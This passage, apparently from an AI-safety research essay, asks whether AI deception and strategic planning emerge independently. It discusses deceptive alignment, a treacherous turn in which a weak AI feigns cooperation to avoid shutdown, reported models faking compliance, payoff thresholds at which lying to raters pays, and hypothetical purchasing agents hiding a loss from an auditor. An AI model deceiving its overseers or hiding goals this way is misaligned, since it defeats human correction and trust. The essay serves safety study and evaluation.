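2. Deception rests on mentalizing, and strategic competence rests on planning.
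3. Abilities that separate in humans can separate in AI.
4. Separable abilities have no fixed order of appearance.

Therefore, deception and strategic competence in AI are independent and may come in either order.

This argument rarely, if ever, appears in print as a whole. People make parts of it in informal online discussions, where they point out that a brilliant engineer may be hopeless at manipulating others, so an AI might be too. Published work on AI usually covers only part of it. *AI Deception* lists deception and long-term planning as separate dangerous capabilities. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also treats them separately and expects them to have different causes. For example, more data from the people who rate a model's answers could help it deceive them, while rewarding it for a whole answer, instead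 of for predicting one word at a time, could encourage it to plan.

Nate Soares takes nearly the opposite view in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that deceptiveness is not a distinct property of an AI's thinking. If deceiving people would serve an AI's objectives, a good general problem-solver will exploit that fact like any other useful fact about the world.

### Separability in humans

B.M. planned normally but took sarcasm literally, which is strong evidence that planning can work without normal mentalizing. The evidence for the opposite pattern is weaker, because G.T.'s poor memory may explain much of her trouble with planning. Developers would prefer an AI system that resembles G.T. and can deceive before it plans well, because they could catch its clumsy deceptions early. But the human cases give more support to a system that resembles B.M. and plans well before it can deceive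 well.

A deeper objection is that mentalizing may itself involve planning. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues studied how people steal each other's snacks and how detectives identify the thief. Their model of the detective uses inverse planning, which infers what someone wanted by finding the goal that would make their actions a sensible plan. Suppose a trail of crumbs takes a long detour past Ben's room. The detour is a poor plan for getting a snack but a sensible one for getting Ben blamed. A detective who could not plan at all would not see that the thief meant to frame Ben.

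But the plans a detective has to reconstruct are usually short. G.T. could follow a captured soldier's double bluff even though she could not organise ten minutes of easy work. So mentalizing may need a little planning and still be separable from the ability to carry out a long plan, which is the ability that matters for strategy.

### What deception and strategy rest on

A computer simulation in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* supports the link between deception and mentalizing. In the simulation, a buyer's choices reveal its preferences to a seller. The researchers gave both agents the ability to reason about each other's thinking, and each tried to maximize its own reward. Buyers began to disguise their preferences, and sellers became suspicious of the buyers' choices. This resembles the experiment in which honest three-year-olds started lying after training in theory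 of mind.

Still, a buyer has no reason to hide a preference unless the seller might exploit it later, so even this deception requires the buyer to think a step ahead. Alon, Barnby and colleagues point out that a deceiver must both create a false belief and hide the true intention. Creating the belief may take one sentence, but the deceiver must hide the intention for as long as the deception lasts. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* describes strategic deception as AI systems carrying out sophisticated planning against their creators, so this kind of deception involves planning by definition.

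Strategy also requires theory of mind when other people can respond. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that people use theory of mind to change what others think and feel, as well as to predict it. Someone whose friend has been stuck in traffic can predict that the friend will be angry and plan how to cheer them up. Similarly, a negotiator can choose a first offer to change what the other side expects.

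Some behaviour that misleads people needs neither theory of mind nor planning in their usual forms. *AI Deception* describes digital organisms that evolved to play dead, by not reproducing, during a test that removed the fastest breeders. Selection alone produced this behaviour, and it was not deception by the strict definition.

The second premise is therefore roughly right only for simple cases:

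| Task | Needs mentalizing | Needs planning |
|---|---|---|
| One-off lie | Yes | Hardly |
| Long plan that nobody opposes | No | Yes |
| Deception kept up under questioning | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy against people who respond | Usually | Yes |

As far as these requirements go, one-off lies and unopposed plans could appear in either order. But a system cannot keep up a deception under questioning until it has enough of both theory of mind and planning. Strategy against other people draws on much the same abilities, so it may well appear at around the same time as this kind of deception.

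### From human brains to language models

G.T.'s pattern of deficits depended partly on which brain regions her arteries supplied. If the arteries affected by her stroke had also supplied the regions she needed for mentalizing, she might have lost both abilities, and her case would not have shown whether they are separable. B.M.'s pattern may reflect an unusual childhood. Neither cause has a close equivalent in a language model, which learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in one body of text.

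According to Steinhardt, this text should teach planning because people usually write with a plan in mind, and novels and histories follow characters who pursue goals over hundreds of pages. A model that can work out what a character is planning will predict the next sentence better. The same reasoning applies to beliefs, since characters often act on false ones. A language model might therefore learn the two abilities together, even if they are separable in humans.

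The usual reply, which is correct, is that a single real case is enough to refute a claim of necessity. B.M. is a counterexample to the claim that *any* mind that plans well must also mentalize well, whatever the cause of his condition. But this establishes very little about language models, because the two abilities could still always occur together in systems trained on human text.

The specialised planning programs show more directly than B.M. that an AI can plan without mentalizing. There is no equally clear example of an AI that can mentalize but not plan, though GPT-4 came closest in 2023.

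Developers might also separate the abilities on purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) describes a proposal by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant that safety researchers should prioritize approaches that work without models of humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they argue that a system with a good psychological model of people could manipulate people much more easily. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video.

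They also acknowledge how difficult this would be. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, and a system that knows nothing about people may be hard to put to use. Soares's argument suggests that a good enough general problem-solver that interacts with people could also work out how they think, much as some autistic people may pass false-belief tests by deliberate reasoning. If so, the two abilities could be separate early in training and the system could still end up with both.

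### Separable abilities can still have an order

The fourth premise is false as it stands. Two abilities can work separately in an adult even if one was needed to learn the other. Davies compares this to the wooden frame that supports an arch until it is finished. Executive function seems to help mentalizing develop in children, but some adults who lose much of their executive function still mentalize well.

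A more defensible premise is that if a mind can *acquire* either ability without the other, neither has to come first. B.M. supports half of that condition, since he apparently learned to plan without ever mentalizing normally. Support for the other half would have to come from a child who learned to mentalize while planning badly. G.T. had learned both abilities decades before her stroke, so she doesn't qualify, and autism research has not produced a clear case.

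Even if the abilities themselves had no fixed order, training could still determine which one developers *see* first. Steinhardt gives an example in which people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that somebody catches gets 1. If p is the chance of getting away with it, deception breaks even when

6.5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 6

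which gives p = 5 / 5.5, or about 91%. A model that could fool the raters 90% of the time would do better to be honest, while one that could fool them 92% of the time would do better to deceive. Steinhardt expects the change to be more gradual in practice, because some questions are easier to lie about than others. But the rate of deception could still rise quickly once a model became good at it.

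The threshold also depends on how harshly raters score the lies they catch. If a caught lie scores 4 instead of 1, the break-even point falls to 80%. Two models with identical abilities could start lying at different stages of training because one had stricter raters. Strict raters might delay the first visible lies until the model was already good at planning, so developers would get their warning late or not at all.

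### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument could support either of two conclusions. The weak one is that no law of cognition forces deception or strategic competence to come first. The strong one is that we cannot predict which will come first. They need different versions of each premise:

| Premise | Enough for the weak conclusion | Needed for the strong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing and planning separate in humans | At least one real case of each pattern | Skill at one says almost nothing about skill at the other |
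| Deception rests on mentalizing, strategy on planning | True of one-off lies and unopposed plans | True of all deception and strategy |
| What separates in humans can separate in AI | Possible in some AI system | Happens in ordinary training |
| Separable abilities have no fixed order | Either can be acquired without the other | Nothing about training favours either order |

The entries in the middle column are mostly plausible. The last is the weakest, because there is no clear case of a mind acquiring mentalizing without planning. The weak conclusion is therefore reasonable for one-off lies and unopposed plans, though there is better support for planning developing first than for deception developing first. It does not cover deceptions that have to withstand questioning, because these cannot develop before the planning they require.

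The right-hand column is much harder to defend. Mentalizing and executive function are correlated in preschoolers, and language models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The table of tasks already contradicts the claim about all deception and strategy. Separable abilities can also develop in a predictable order, as walking and speaking do in children. Someone who knows what data a model will learn from and what its developers will reward may be able to make a good guess at the order in which its abilities will develop.

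### Published views on which comes first

Few authors have addressed the order directly, and those who have usually mean deception by an AI with its own aims. *Treacherous Turn* summarises a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, partly to give its programmers less reason to shut it down or modify its goals. It pursues its own aims only once nobody can stop it. To do this deliberately, the AI would need to deceive people and plan far ahead while still weak, so developers would not see a period of clumsy lying.

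Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. He is in effect claiming that sustained deception requires a lot of planning. If he is right, a system with bad aims would probably give itself away if it tried to keep up a long pretence. But his argument doesn't apply to one-off lies.

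A commentary published by LawAI and Lawfare suggests that deception came first. Written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reports that AI systems had tried to resist human control by lying and faking compliance, but that Claude and GPT-4 were not yet smart enough to succeed. The models it describes are now old, and even at the time, those failures could have reflected poor planning, poor mentalizing or both.

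Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives the most detailed argument about the order in which a model acquires goals and abilities. In deceptive alignment, a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Wheaton argues that this is very unlikely if the model understands what its developers want before it starts strongly pursuing goals. Training could then direct the model towards what it understands them to want, and it would never form a separate goal to hide. The danger arises if the model acquires some other goal, learns to look far ahead and recognises that it is in training, all before it understands what the developers want.

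Wheaton's argument concerns goals more than abilities, but understanding what developers want resembles mentalizing, and pursuing distant goals requires planning. On this view, a model would be safer if it understood people before it learned to plan strategically. This conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to build capable AI without human models, although both approaches aim to prevent manipulation. Wheaton relies on training to give the model the right goal, while Kumar and Garrabrant want it to know too little about people to manipulate them, even if its goal is wrong.

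### A fluent deceiver and a strong planner

Two hypothetical AI systems each manage a company's purchasing for six months. Each has lost money on a bad contract and will reach its targets more easily if the auditor doesn't find out.

The first system deceives fluently but plans poorly. When the auditor asks about a missing delivery, the system infers that she hasn't seen the warehouse records and blames a storm. The answer is convincing, but the system hasn't checked whether the supplier's emails mention a storm, and a week later it tells the accountant that the goods were faulty. Suppose each of its answers has a 95% chance of holding up, independently of the others. The chance that all of its answers to 20 questions hold up is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

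Evaluators would see the system score well on short deception tests, do poorly on long tasks, and contradict itself whenever they compared its statements. But they might be misled if they tested it only in long conversations. Under Steinhardt's scoring, with one rating for the whole conversation, lying would be worthwhile if the system expected one question (95%) but not if it expected two (90%). Training could therefore teach it to lie in short exchanges and be honest in longer ones. It could still do harm, because many frauds need only one convincing message.

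The second system is a strong planner that models people poorly. It works out a sequence of 30 transfers so that every account balances at the end of the month. It doesn't predict that the auditor will wonder why so much money is moving at night, and it leaves the plan in its working notes because it doesn't account for the possibility that someone might read them. Evaluators would see excellent planning scores, mistakes about what people know or suspect, and open misconduct during a long trial.

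That misconduct would be a useful warning only if the evaluators responded to it well. They might train the system until the suspicious transfers stopped. But the training could have either removed the system's goal of hiding the loss or taught it what auditors notice. The evaluators couldn't tell which by repeating the same trial, because the system would behave the same way in both cases.

A planner can also mislead people without modelling them, as Kumar and Garrabrant explain in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Suppose developers try 100 versions of a planner, 20 that produce sound plans and 80 that produce flawed ones, and testers spot 90% of the flawed plans. The testers approve 28 versions, and eight of those (29%) have flaws the testers can't see, even though no version tried to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the problem to be worse if the planner does model people, because it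 can aim for plans that look good. If the testers then caught only half the flawed plans, they would approve 60 versions, two thirds of them flawed.

Testing one ability would give evaluators only a rough idea of the other. If planning and deception scores had a correlation of 0.6 across AI systems, knowing a system's planning score would narrow the likely range of its deception score by 20%, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.88, which the strongest general factor in language models implies, would narrow the range by about half. Both imaginary systems are also exceptions to the trend, so predictions based on it would be especially misleading for them.

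Both systems would fail a combined test, such as a month of dealing with a suspicious auditor, but the result might not reveal why either failed. Evaluators need to know why, because developers can often supply the missing ability from outside. GPT-5.4 planned much better when researchers had it use a formal planning language, and a fluent deceiver could get similar help. A strong planner could get help with modelling people. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a two-stage system for deceiving other language-model agents in a text-based role-playing game, and part of that system infers what the target is like. G.T. could not borrow someone else's ability to plan, but a single software update might give an AI system a planning tool after evaluators had finished their tests.
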